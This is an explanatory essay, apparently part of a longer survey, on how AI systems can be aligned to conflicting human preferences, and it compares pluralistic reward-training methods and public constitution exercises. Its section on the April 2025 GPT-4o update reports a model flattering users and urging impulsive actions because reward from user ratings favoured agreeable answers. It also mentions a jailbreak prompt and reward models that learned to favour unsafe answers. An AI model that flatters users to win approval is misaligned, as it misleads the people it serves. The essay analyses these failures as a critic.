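The principle has a lot in its favour. People usually know more about their own lives than an AI company does. If a student would rather read about campus life, the company needs a good reason to insist on something else. The economist John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports averaging people's benefits, argued in his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person.

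The alternative also requires someone to judge what is good, and people don't agree on who that should be. Gabriel borrows the philosopher John Rawls's point that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live. Even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone with evidence and argument. Building that theory into a powerful technology would force it on people who reject it.

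User preferences also act as a check on developers. A company worried about bad publicity might like an assistant that declines to give opinions on controversial topics, but PRISM's participants tended to reject answers that did this. If the company can dismiss any user's choice it considers mistaken, preferences no longer provide this check.

However, the argument from respect is a reason to follow people's judgement, so it applies to a choice between two answers only to the extent that the choice expresses their judgement.

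### When a choice doesn't express a value

Lambert cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same thing as a preference, and Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone might pick a flattering answer and also wish that flattery didn't work on them, but the record would include only the pick.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give an example of a choice that is easy to misread. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, longer answer, it says which words it doesn't understand and asks for more context. The rater preferred the longer answer. A language model asked to explain this choice might propose a requirement to give more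 detail, but the rater's written reason was that the shorter answer seemed snarky and dismissive.

Bell and colleagues therefore extract requirements from raters' reasons as well as their choices. They add general principles from what PRISM's participants wrote in the opening survey. The reasons mostly concerned direct, correct and helpful answers, while tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in the survey.

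This difference is unsurprising, because raters rarely see abusive answers from a model that developers have already trained not to be abusive. Gabriel makes a similar point about emergencies, which matter a great deal morally but seldom appear in records of behaviour. So some of the requirements people care about most may be nearly absent from their choices.

In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one from Inverse Constitutional AI, both for themselves and for general use. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of asking for reasons, because only the new constitution drew on the survey statements. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally well on benchmarks, although Bell and colleagues noticed that answers from the model trained on theirs emphasized ethics and safety more.

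A defender of preferences can accept all of this. One choice is ambiguous, but thousands of choices in which length and tone vary separately are much less ambiguous, and asking people for their reasons is another way to find out what they want. The flurk example is a good argument for collecting better evidence, but it doesn't show that developers should aim at something other than preferences.

### Uninformed and adapted preferences

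Better evidence of what people want doesn't help if they want something that is bad for them. Gabriel says this can happen when people don't know the consequences, have an addiction, or give too little weight to the future. A student might choose B because they wrongly assume that their family earns too much to qualify for aid.

One remedy is to follow informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Harsanyi proposed something similar, discounting choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that this makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. The objection about liberty is serious for AI developers, because a company that decides which choices are rash can overrule almost anyone. Gabriel adds that a person can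 have full information, reason perfectly and still want to harm themselves or others.

A developer can avoid some of this by giving raters the facts and asking them again, instead of guessing what they would say. If the students learned how much their costs might fall with aid, some of the 80 might switch to A. They would still be making the choice themselves, so Heath's objection would be much weaker.

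More information may not help people who have stopped wanting something because they believe they can't have it. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster asks in *Sour grapes* (2010), a chapter that first appeared in 1982, why satisfying people's wants should be the test of justice if those wants have already adjusted to what is possible. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, this adjustment happens without people noticing and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The foreword to a reissue of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* adds that if preferences adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, so they would give no reason to choose one policy over another.

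Sen applied the idea to poverty, observing in a passage Gabriel quotes that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than people who grew up with more. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite both Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on how preferences adapt to what is available.

Suppose that 8 of the 20 students who need aid have decided that college isn't for people like them. They find information about aid pointless, so they choose B, and the vote becomes 88 to 12. Their votes reduce support for the requirement to cover aid, even though they might gain most from it. Reweighting the raters to match the affected population would have given A 40% of the vote when all 20 chose A, but now gives it 24%.

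But adaptation isn't always a mistake. Someone who couldn't get into medical school may come to love nursing and have no regrets, even when they know how the preference arose. Outsiders can also use the idea of adaptation to dismiss what poor people say, although well-off people adapt too. The 80 students, for example, may find aid uninteresting because they have never needed it.

Gabriel considers basing AI on people's interests instead, such as health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. People disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want. A student who has given up on college still has an interest in education. But interests don't settle conflicts between people, and acting on them can be wrong, since stealing may be in someone's interest. An assistant that kept overriding a user's wishes would also harm the user's interest in autonomy.

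In the college example, a developer can serve the students' interests without overriding anyone's preferences by including a short paragraph on aid. Students who have never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask for that paragraph, and anyone who doesn't want to read it can skip it. When a developer suspects that people's preferences are uninformed or adapted, adding an option is easier to justify than taking one away.

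### What user feedback did to GPT-4o

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, showed OpenAI that what users like can differ from what is good for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

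OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, and their relative weights affect the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, the ratings probably amplified the problem. OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of these changes.

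User preferences also influenced the decision to release the model. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, and its results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it, so the written requirement did not stop the launch.

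A defender of preferences could say that OpenAI measured them badly. OpenAI was watching user feedback after the release, among other signals, when it decided to withdraw the update. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

That would probably help, but someone can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time. A user whose assistant praised a poor business plan may blame the market when the business fails. To catch such cases, a developer needs a standard that doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased, such as whether the assistant pointed out an obvious flaw in the plan.

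The episode also doesn't show that experts should always overrule users. OpenAI described one launch where the testers' doubts proved right, and didn't say how often similar doubts had been wrong. It now says it will block launches over problems with behaviour, even when user trials look good.

### Preferences that affect other people

The case for respecting users' judgement is strongest when the consequences fall on them and much weaker when someone else is harmed. Gabriel notes that people have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality and private behaviour, and that some people want others to suffer. Automatically counting such preferences could restrict other people's freedom.

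Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. He thought utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, so it can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. This is reasonable, but it relies on a moral standard that doesn't come from adding up preferences, because it rules out some preferences however many people hold them.

Looking only at motives would still miss a lot of harm. Tan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, without any ill will towards the writers. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto here, because users were asked only about their own enjoyment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a real example of this problem, where the pursuit of user engagement has helped spread misinformation online.

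A developer could hardly follow LMArena users when they vote against refusing toxic requests. Movva and colleagues tested the effect of reversing such votes. They found the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on up to 1,000 of them, and used the altered data to train a small reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B.

On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, the model trained on the original votes was right 8.9% of the time. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model had learned to favour unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 labels raised accuracy to 46.2%. Scores on other tasks, including maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

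The improvement is large for so few changes, though the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The scores also don't show whether it now rates refusals too highly. Movva and colleagues chose the pairs by the strength of a feature, so some of the votes they reversed may have been reasonable objections to the refusal of a harmless request.

The same correction also affects which companies look successful. When Movva and colleagues applied it to the leaderboard, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Whoever decides which votes are mistakes can therefore change the ranking as well as the training data.

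### Standards that come from the assistant's role

Tan and colleagues propose treating preferences as evidence about a standard, rather than as the thing an assistant should satisfy. They point out that developers already do this to some extent. Developers usually ask raters a question such as which response is more helpful or less harmful, and the raters' choices are judgements about that question. A rater can judge that an answer is better for the person who asked without wanting it themselves.

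For a general assistant, Tan and colleagues would derive the standard from the idea of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user values. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It puts the user's deeper values ahead of an immediate request that conflicts with them, and it won't directly harm others on the user's behalf.

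In the college example, these norms imply fairly clearly that the assistant shouldn't write as if money were no concern, because it doesn't know whether the student can afford college. It could briefly mention financial aid or ask about the student's finances. The 80 students might even agree if the developer asked them what an assistant should tell a student whose finances it doesn't know, instead of which answer they would rather read.

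Tan and colleagues think a single score from a reward model can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. User preferences are also a reasonable guide to layout. The proposal matters most when an answer involves values that people disagree about how to weigh.

One difficulty is deciding what a good assistant does. A business that wants its customers to stay online longer has a different idea of the role than they do. Tan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate the standards, and that agreeing on standards should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

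Agreement on general wording can hide a lot of disagreement. Gabriel describes a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness, privacy and transparency. The documents differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies and other private organisations had written the largest share, and some regions, including Africa and Central Asia, were underrepresented.

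If people can't agree, a developer could ask what they would agree to under fair conditions. Gabriel discusses Rawls's version of this idea, in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. If someone behind the veil knows only that one student in five needs aid, their expected benefit from each answer is the average from the earlier example, 0.92 for A and 0.80 for B.

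Harsanyi thought that a person in this position should choose the answer with the higher average, which is A. Rawls gave priority to the worst-off, who also do better under A, with a benefit of at least 0.9 instead of 0. The two philosophers disagreed about what people would choose behind the veil, but here both would favour A, even though 80% of the students voted against it.

With real users, a developer would have to estimate the benefits and could choose estimates that support the answer it already wanted. Hypothetical agreement can help a developer reason about fairness, but it doesn't mean that anyone has agreed.

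### Who may edit the requirements?

If someone reversed 1,000 of the votes used to train a reward model, nobody could tell by looking at the model's scores. With a written list of requirements, a developer could delete one to comply with every request and add one to refuse help with violence, and anyone comparing the two versions could see exactly what had changed. Sodhi and colleagues warn, however, that such an edit might not reliably change the trained assistant.

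The developer doesn't gain the right to make the edit just because it is visible. Sodhi and colleagues write that human preferences are "not automatically human intent", which is a fair warning about rewarding confidence and polish over accuracy. But a company that corrects preferences to match intent may be using its own intent rather than its users'.

Whether the edit is paternalistic depends on whom it protects. A user who wants instructions for hurting someone can't consent on the victim's behalf, so refusing isn't paternalistic. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else.

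LMArena voters also disfavoured answers that avoided sexual roleplay or descriptions, by 14 points, and Movva and colleagues also classed this preference as potentially unsafe. Overriding it is much harder to defend by Mill's principle if the user is an adult writing fiction. A developer may have other reasons for doing so, such as not knowing the user's age, but it should state them instead of grouping the request with violent crime.

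Flattery is a less clear case because it mainly harms the person who likes it. Still, someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for their business plan probably believes the praise, so they haven't knowingly chosen to be misled. Requiring an assistant to mention serious flaws gives users more information for their own decision, and they can still go ahead with the plan. Refusing to discuss the plan until they changed it would be paternalistic.

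The choice between expert and lay judgement also depends on what the requirement concerns. A doctor is better than a patient at spotting a wrong dose, but the patient knows better whether they understood the explanation. Tan and colleagues suggest giving more influence to the people a harm affects most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. By that standard, the 20 students who need aid are experts on what happens when an answer omits aid, and a financial aid officer on whether the answer states the rules correctly.

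By choosing the experts, a developer can also choose the result. Population B's experts may judge accuracy better than ordinary users do, but their judgement isn't independent of OpenAI, whose policies they knew well. A developer that asks only experts also loses the check that ordinary users' choices provide.

According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), people need to agree collectively on the principles for AI to prevent some from imposing their views on others. In Tan and colleagues' demanding version of this standard, a developer should be able to justify a requirement to each person it affects on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

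Even without such an agreement, a developer can make its edits easier to challenge by publishing the extracted list and the edited one, with a reason for each change and the share of choices the change overrides. In the college example, the developer would have to say that it removed a requirement matching 80% of the choices, because some students might miss out on college without information about aid. A user who made one of those choices could then argue that a link to a separate page on aid would be enough. The developer would still decide whether to act on the objection, unless a public process had the authority to decide instead.

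## Can training methods respect disagreement?

A developer who knows about the 80-20 split in the college example can manually add a requirement to cover financial aid. Most disagreements in preference data are harder to spot, because nobody recorded who made each choice or why. Several research groups have therefore changed the training method so that a minority's choices can affect the result.

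### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. The range represents how the score would vary with the hidden context, such as who is judging. In one version, the scores for an answer follow a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The chance that answer a beats answer b is then:

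P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) - μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training minimises -log P for the recorded choices, as for an ordinary reward model. Another version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so the distribution of scores can have any shape.

The ranges can show how much hidden context a dataset contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues measure this with r², the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between answers:

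r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an answer)

In the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for Anthropic's helpfulness choices, 0.77 for its harmlessness choices and 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. An r² of 0.53 therefore occurred with mixed standards in the first version and with a single standard in the second, so a developer would need a comparison dataset to interpret it.

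The developer can also use the ranges to be cautious, ranking answers by their first percentile instead of their mean. One jailbreak prompt was a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal, but its range was so wide that its first percentile was lower.

In the jailbreak test, the new model scored the harmful answer higher less often when it used the first percentile instead of the mean. The rate fell from 32.1% of pairs to 13.4% with evenly spaced scores, and from 30.5% to 20.3% with the bell-curve version. The rate for an ordinary reward model trained on both sets of choices was 25.1%. With evenly spaced scores, the new model's accuracy at predicting the more helpful answer was 66.2% whether it used the mean or the first percentile, two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

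This experiment mixed two labelling standards, which conflict more sharply than most people disagree with each other. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used predicted ranges to find the pairs that raters disagreed on in MultiPref, they got an AUC of only 0.615.

In the college example, B should have the wider range because it suits 80 students and fails the other 20, so a cautious rule would choose A. But the vote alone doesn't show whose range is wider. The formula gives B an 80% chance of being preferred if its mean is 0.84 higher and the two variances add up to 1. If all the variance belongs to B, its first percentile is 2.33 below its mean and the cautious rule chooses A, but if all the variance belongs to A, the rule chooses B. Comparisons with other answers might show which range is wider, but Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true range.

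Distributional preference learning needs no information about raters, but it still produces one ranking for everyone. If it ranks answers cautiously, by a low percentile of their estimated scores, a few people's strong dislike can block an answer. At the first percentile, 2% of raters may be enough.

### Putting the worst-off group first

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) builds priority for the worst-off into the training objective. The developer trains a reward model for each group of raters, then looks for a single assistant that maximises:

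(lowest average reward of any group) - β × (distance from the starting model)

The paper takes this aim from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which is to judge a society by how its worst-off members fare. The developer must know or infer the raters' groups, but doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to, because everyone gets the same assistant.

In the earlier table of benefits, A gives 0.9 to the 80 students who don't need aid and 1 to the 20 who do, while B gives them 1 and 0. If we treat these benefits as rewards and ignore the drift penalty, always writing B leaves the 20 students who need aid worse off, with 0, while always writing A leaves the other 80 worse off, with 0.9. Under the rule, the assistant therefore writes B about 9% of the time, which gives both groups about 0.91. Students who need aid miss the information in one answer out of eleven so that the others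 gain about 0.01.

The formula doesn't account for group size. Suppose a third group, 1% of students, gets 0.3 from either answer. A new answer, C, gives them 0.35 and everyone else 0.5. The rule selects C, although it helps the small group by only 0.05 and cuts the average benefit from about 0.91 to 0.50. Someone who gives the worst-off absolute priority may accept this. But the result depends heavily on who defines the groups, since any new subgroup could determine the outcome.

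These calculations also assume that benefits to different groups share a scale, which reward models don't provide. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model wouldn't change its predictions of which answers the group prefers, but that group would then almost never count as the worst off. To apply the rule, the developer has to decide what it means to treat two groups equally well, and the groups' choices between answers don't show this.

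The method also takes a lot of compute. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less compute, attributes this to training several reward models and running reinforcement learning on them. It also says that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

### Letting answers compete

Nash learning needs no groups. Gölz and colleagues describe it as a game between two players who each submit an answer to the same prompt. A player's payoff is the share of raters who prefer that player's answer minus the share who prefer the opponent's. Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that is an equilibrium of this game. In voting theory, the same rule is called maximal lotteries.

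If one answer wins a majority against every rival, the model at equilibrium gives that answer every time, provided the limit on drift allows it. The developer's choice of which answers to include therefore affects Nash learning less than it affects a reward model. In the earlier example with 60 students who preferred B, adding a clumsier copy of A made the reward model switch from B to A. Nash learning would have stayed with B, which still beats both rivals 60-40.

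Majority preferences can also be circular. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time, so two people who ask the same question may get different advice.

The ethical view behind Nash learning is majority rule, with every rater's choice counting equally. If raters in the college example voted 80-20 for B, a model trained this way would give B to everyone.

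### Several reward models in proportion

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, try to preserve the split itself. They train several reward models and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For each pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer an answer should match the share of raters who prefer it:

calibration error = average of (weight preferring the first answer - share of raters preferring it)²

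In the college example, a single reward model that ranks B first has an error of (1 - 0.8)², or 0.04. Adding a model that ranks A first, with a weight of 0.2, brings the error to zero.

Finding a perfect set of models is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues add one model at a time. They train the first on the share of raters who chose each answer. If it favours B in the college example, it overstates B's support by 20 points. They train the next model on that error, which pushes it towards A. After each addition, they recalculate all the weights. The procedure doesn't require raters' identities, but it does require several raters' judgments of each pair, which most preference datasets lack.

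Halpern and colleagues compared sets of up to eight models with the best possible single model, which always picks the majority's choice. Sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error than the single model on all four datasets tested, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

Beating a single model is easy when raters are closely divided. Two reward models with exactly opposite rankings and equal weights would make the useless prediction of a 50-50 split on every pair. If m is the share of raters in the majority, the two models' error on a pair is (m - 0.5)², and the single model's is (1 - m)². The single model's error is larger by 0.75 - m, so the two models have the lower average error whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. Beating a single model means more on a dataset of Reddit summaries, where the average majority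 is 84%, and on PersonalLLM, where it is 76%, although the votes in PersonalLLM come from models instead of people.

A well-calibrated set may also contain no model that matches any actual rater's preferences. Suppose 20% of students want information about aid and, on another prompt, 20% want information about cheap housing. They could be the same students or different ones. The shares are the same either way, so one model that favors both kinds of information fits as well as two models that each favor one. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous choices can't reveal the true mixture, and aim only for some set that matches the shares.

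They also worry about models with extreme views, and prove that a developer can remove the most extreme ones without losing much calibration. They measure extremity by how often a model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater. If the college prompt were the only one, the minority's model, which favours A, would disagree with 80% of raters, and the best single model with 20%. A filter that allowed at most twice the best model's disagreement, or 40%, would remove the minority's model. Over many prompts that model would probably survive, since students who need aid presumably agree with the others about most things.

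Each reward model trains its own assistant, and the developer must then decide which answer a user sees. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers or merging them into one, letting users choose an assistant that suits them, or picking an assistant at random in proportion to its weight. If everyone must get the same answer, merging is the natural choice, and in the college example it could produce an answer about campus life with a short paragraph on aid. Picking an assistant at random preserves the 80-20 split but serves the students badly. Those who need aid would get answer A only one time in five, and the average benefit would be 0.82, barely above the 0.80 from always giving B. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer may be better than reflecting the split.

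### Reward components for different users

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) breaks a reward model into parts that a developer can recombine for each user. A reward model's last step multiplies an embedding of the answer by a list of weights, which can be thought of as a direction in the space of embeddings. Luo and colleagues subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's in about 550,000 pairs, then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a small reward model, and they call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

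To adapt to a user, the method checks how well each component predicts a few of that user's choices:

weight of a component = exp(-its loss) / (sum of exp(-loss) over all components)

If two components had losses of 0.3 and 1.3, their weights would be 73% and 27%. The developer doesn't need to retrain anything or know who supplied the original data.

Luo and colleagues used 100 components and tested them on five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour. With a small base model and five examples of each quality, average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary reward model. On RewardBench, with 15 examples per category, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 81.4%. The gains were smaller with a larger base model, from 84.4% to 93.1% on the five qualities and from 87.1% to 88.5% on RewardBench.

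The ordinary reward model wasn't given the extra examples, so part of the gain comes from having them. When Luo and colleagues replaced the components with random directions, weighted in the same way, the small model still reached 84.8% on the five qualities. On that measure, nearly three-quarters of the improvement didn't depend on finding meaningful components. Random directions were less reliable with the larger model, where one kind did slightly worse than the ordinary reward model.

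The tests also measured adaptation to only one quality at a time, but a real user might want humour in a birthday message and rigour in a medical answer. Performance was unstable with only three examples. Luo and colleagues didn't examine every component, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences, which a user's choices might then activate. If one answer has to serve everyone, the developer must choose a single set of weights for the whole population, which produces an ordinary reward model again.

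### Personal requirements

The components in Luo and colleagues' method have no descriptions, so a developer can't easily choose which preferences to personalise. WIMHF's features have descriptions, and Movva and colleagues used these features to personalise only formatting in Community Alignment, where they estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs to lists.

They first fitted a general model to the half of raters who had judged the fewest conversations. For each of the more active raters, they used between 1 and 16 conversations to estimate a personal coefficient for the paragraph feature. The estimate starts at the general value and moves away from it as evidence accumulates, so one odd choice has little effect. With 16 conversations, the AUC on each rater's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were used, choosing those whose answers differed most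 in format gave larger gains.

The improvement is small, as expected when only one feature changes and every other preference stays at the general value. Movva and colleagues accept that less transparent methods may predict choices better, but their method lets a developer see exactly what the system has learned about a user and keep politics out of the personalization.

A written rubric for each user could cover far more than formatting. Inverse Constitutional AI has produced constitutions for individual users from as few as 9 choices, but so little data makes coincidences likely. About 9% of principles unrelated to a user's choices would still match at least 7 of the 9 by chance, and so look convincing.

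People's inconsistency adds to the problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that participants repeated 51 of 75 choices after three days. If each choice is equally reliable and the errors are independent, that rate implies a choice matches the person's settled preference about 80% of the time. A personal rubric therefore needs either many more choices or a general rubric to start from, as in Movva and colleagues' method.

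Even an accurate personal rubric can harm the user. The student who wrongly assumes that their family earns too much to qualify for financial aid keeps choosing answers that don't mention it, so their rubric rewards omitting the information that would correct the mistake. Movva and colleagues cite the risk of echo chambers as a reason to personalise style but not political content, and Halpern and colleagues cite it as one reason to use a few reward models instead of one per person. Neither restriction completely solves the problem, because whether to mention financial aid is a question of content but not obviously a political one.

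### How the methods compare

| Method | Information needed about people | If one answer must serve everyone | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | None | Picks the answer with the best low-end score | A few people's dislike can block an answer |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Raters' groups | Favours the worst-off group | Tiny groups can decide the outcome |
| Nash learning | None | Gives a mix that no other mix beats | A majority can still overrule a minority |
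| GLHF | Groups of raters and users | Uses one group containing everyone | Users must reveal their groups |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | None, but several raters per pair | Merges several answers or picks one at random | The models may not match real viewpoints |
| Decomposed Reward Models | A few choices from each user | Becomes an ordinary reward model | Components may capture harmful preferences |
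| WIMHF personalisation | Each rater's identity and past choices | Uses the average preference | Small gains, and a risk of echo chambers if extended to content |

The published results don't show which method is best, because each group of researchers measured something different. Jailbreak rates, calibration error and accuracy on humorous answers can't be compared directly.

Brodkey and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, but they didn't include MaxMin-RLHF or pairwise calibrated rewards. Their two studies compared ordinary Nash learning with GLHF, which extends it to separate groups.

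To test whether GLHF's advantage came from knowing the groups, they also ran it with a single group containing everyone. The worst-served group's average distortion rose from 1.08 to 1.25 in the coffee study, close to Nash learning's 1.28. In the study with simulated personas, it rose from 1.07 to 1.35, about the same as Nash learning's 1.36. The training procedure did little for the worst-served group without information about who belonged to it.

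GLHF could also choose which pairs to ask about, while Nash learning received random ones. In a version with noisier choices, Brodkey and colleagues gave both methods the same random comparisons. GLHF's distortion was 1.105 for coffee and 1.103 for the personas, compared with 1.267 and 1.316 for Nash learning. GLHF's advantage therefore doesn't depend on choosing the pairs.

The design still favours GLHF in one respect. Brodkey and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the ratings to help choose the groups, and deliberately included some groups whose tastes differed from the average. A developer who grouped students by age and gender might never create a group for those who need aid. GLHF's guarantee would then not protect the students who most need a different answer, even though it would cover every group the developer had created.

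## Can the public choose the requirements directly?

A student who needs financial aid could tell the developer that an assistant should mention it. Nobody would then have to infer this from the student's choices or think of the right group in advance. A few organisations have asked people for requirements this way, usually about a thousand at a time.

### A constitution from a public vote

In 2023, Anthropic ran such an exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match on race because they depended on a survey company's demographic data. They also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced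 poor data.

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

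Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, and rewrote some unclear ones. They also removed requests that a constitution couldn't make the model carry out, such as reporting illegal activity. That made sense for a chatbot in 2023, but an assistant that can send email could report a crime, and people would probably disagree about whether it should.

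To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and the measure multiplies the groups' levels of support:

consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × ...

There were two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77, while one with 95% and 60% scores 0.57. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723.

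They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction for choosing between answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but even this edit replaces a rule that an answer can break with a comparison in which one of the two answers must be chosen.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the assistant should do rather than what it should avoid.

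### How the trained model compared

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Both models also learned from the same human choices about helpfulness, so the public's constitution replaced only part of what training rewarded.

The models performed almost identically on tests of language and maths. On BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The difference was larger for disability than for most other categories, which fits the public's principle on accessibility. But with only one model per constitution, the comparison can't show which principle was responsible.

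People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. On harm, the model based on Anthropic's standard constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant, and it's unclear which model was less harmful because the paper labels the score "harmfulness" in a table and "harmlessness" in the text.

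None of these tests measures whether the public model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. Huang and colleagues offer examples instead. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But they had written some of their prompts to bring out differences between the two constitutions.

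### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI had previously given ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to influence AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, reports that these experiments had problems with shifting public opinion, biased selection of participants and polarising issues.

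In its own 2025 exercise, OpenAI asked people to judge answers and then turned their judgements into proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, all of them able to read English and a third of them in the US. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking.

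A GPT-5 model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which participants didn't read. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't show how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, so it might have agreed with participants nearly as often without the Spec. OpenAI doesn't report a score for the model without the Spec.

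OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a language model proposed changes and kept those that made the ranking model agree more with participants' choices, much as extraction methods do with preference pairs. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher recognised that participants would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

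OpenAI's staff made the final decisions. Two outside summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same account of the main results. OpenAI clarified that the assistant may write political content for a broad audience on any topic or politician, as long as the content doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their individual characteristics. Many participants wanted content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

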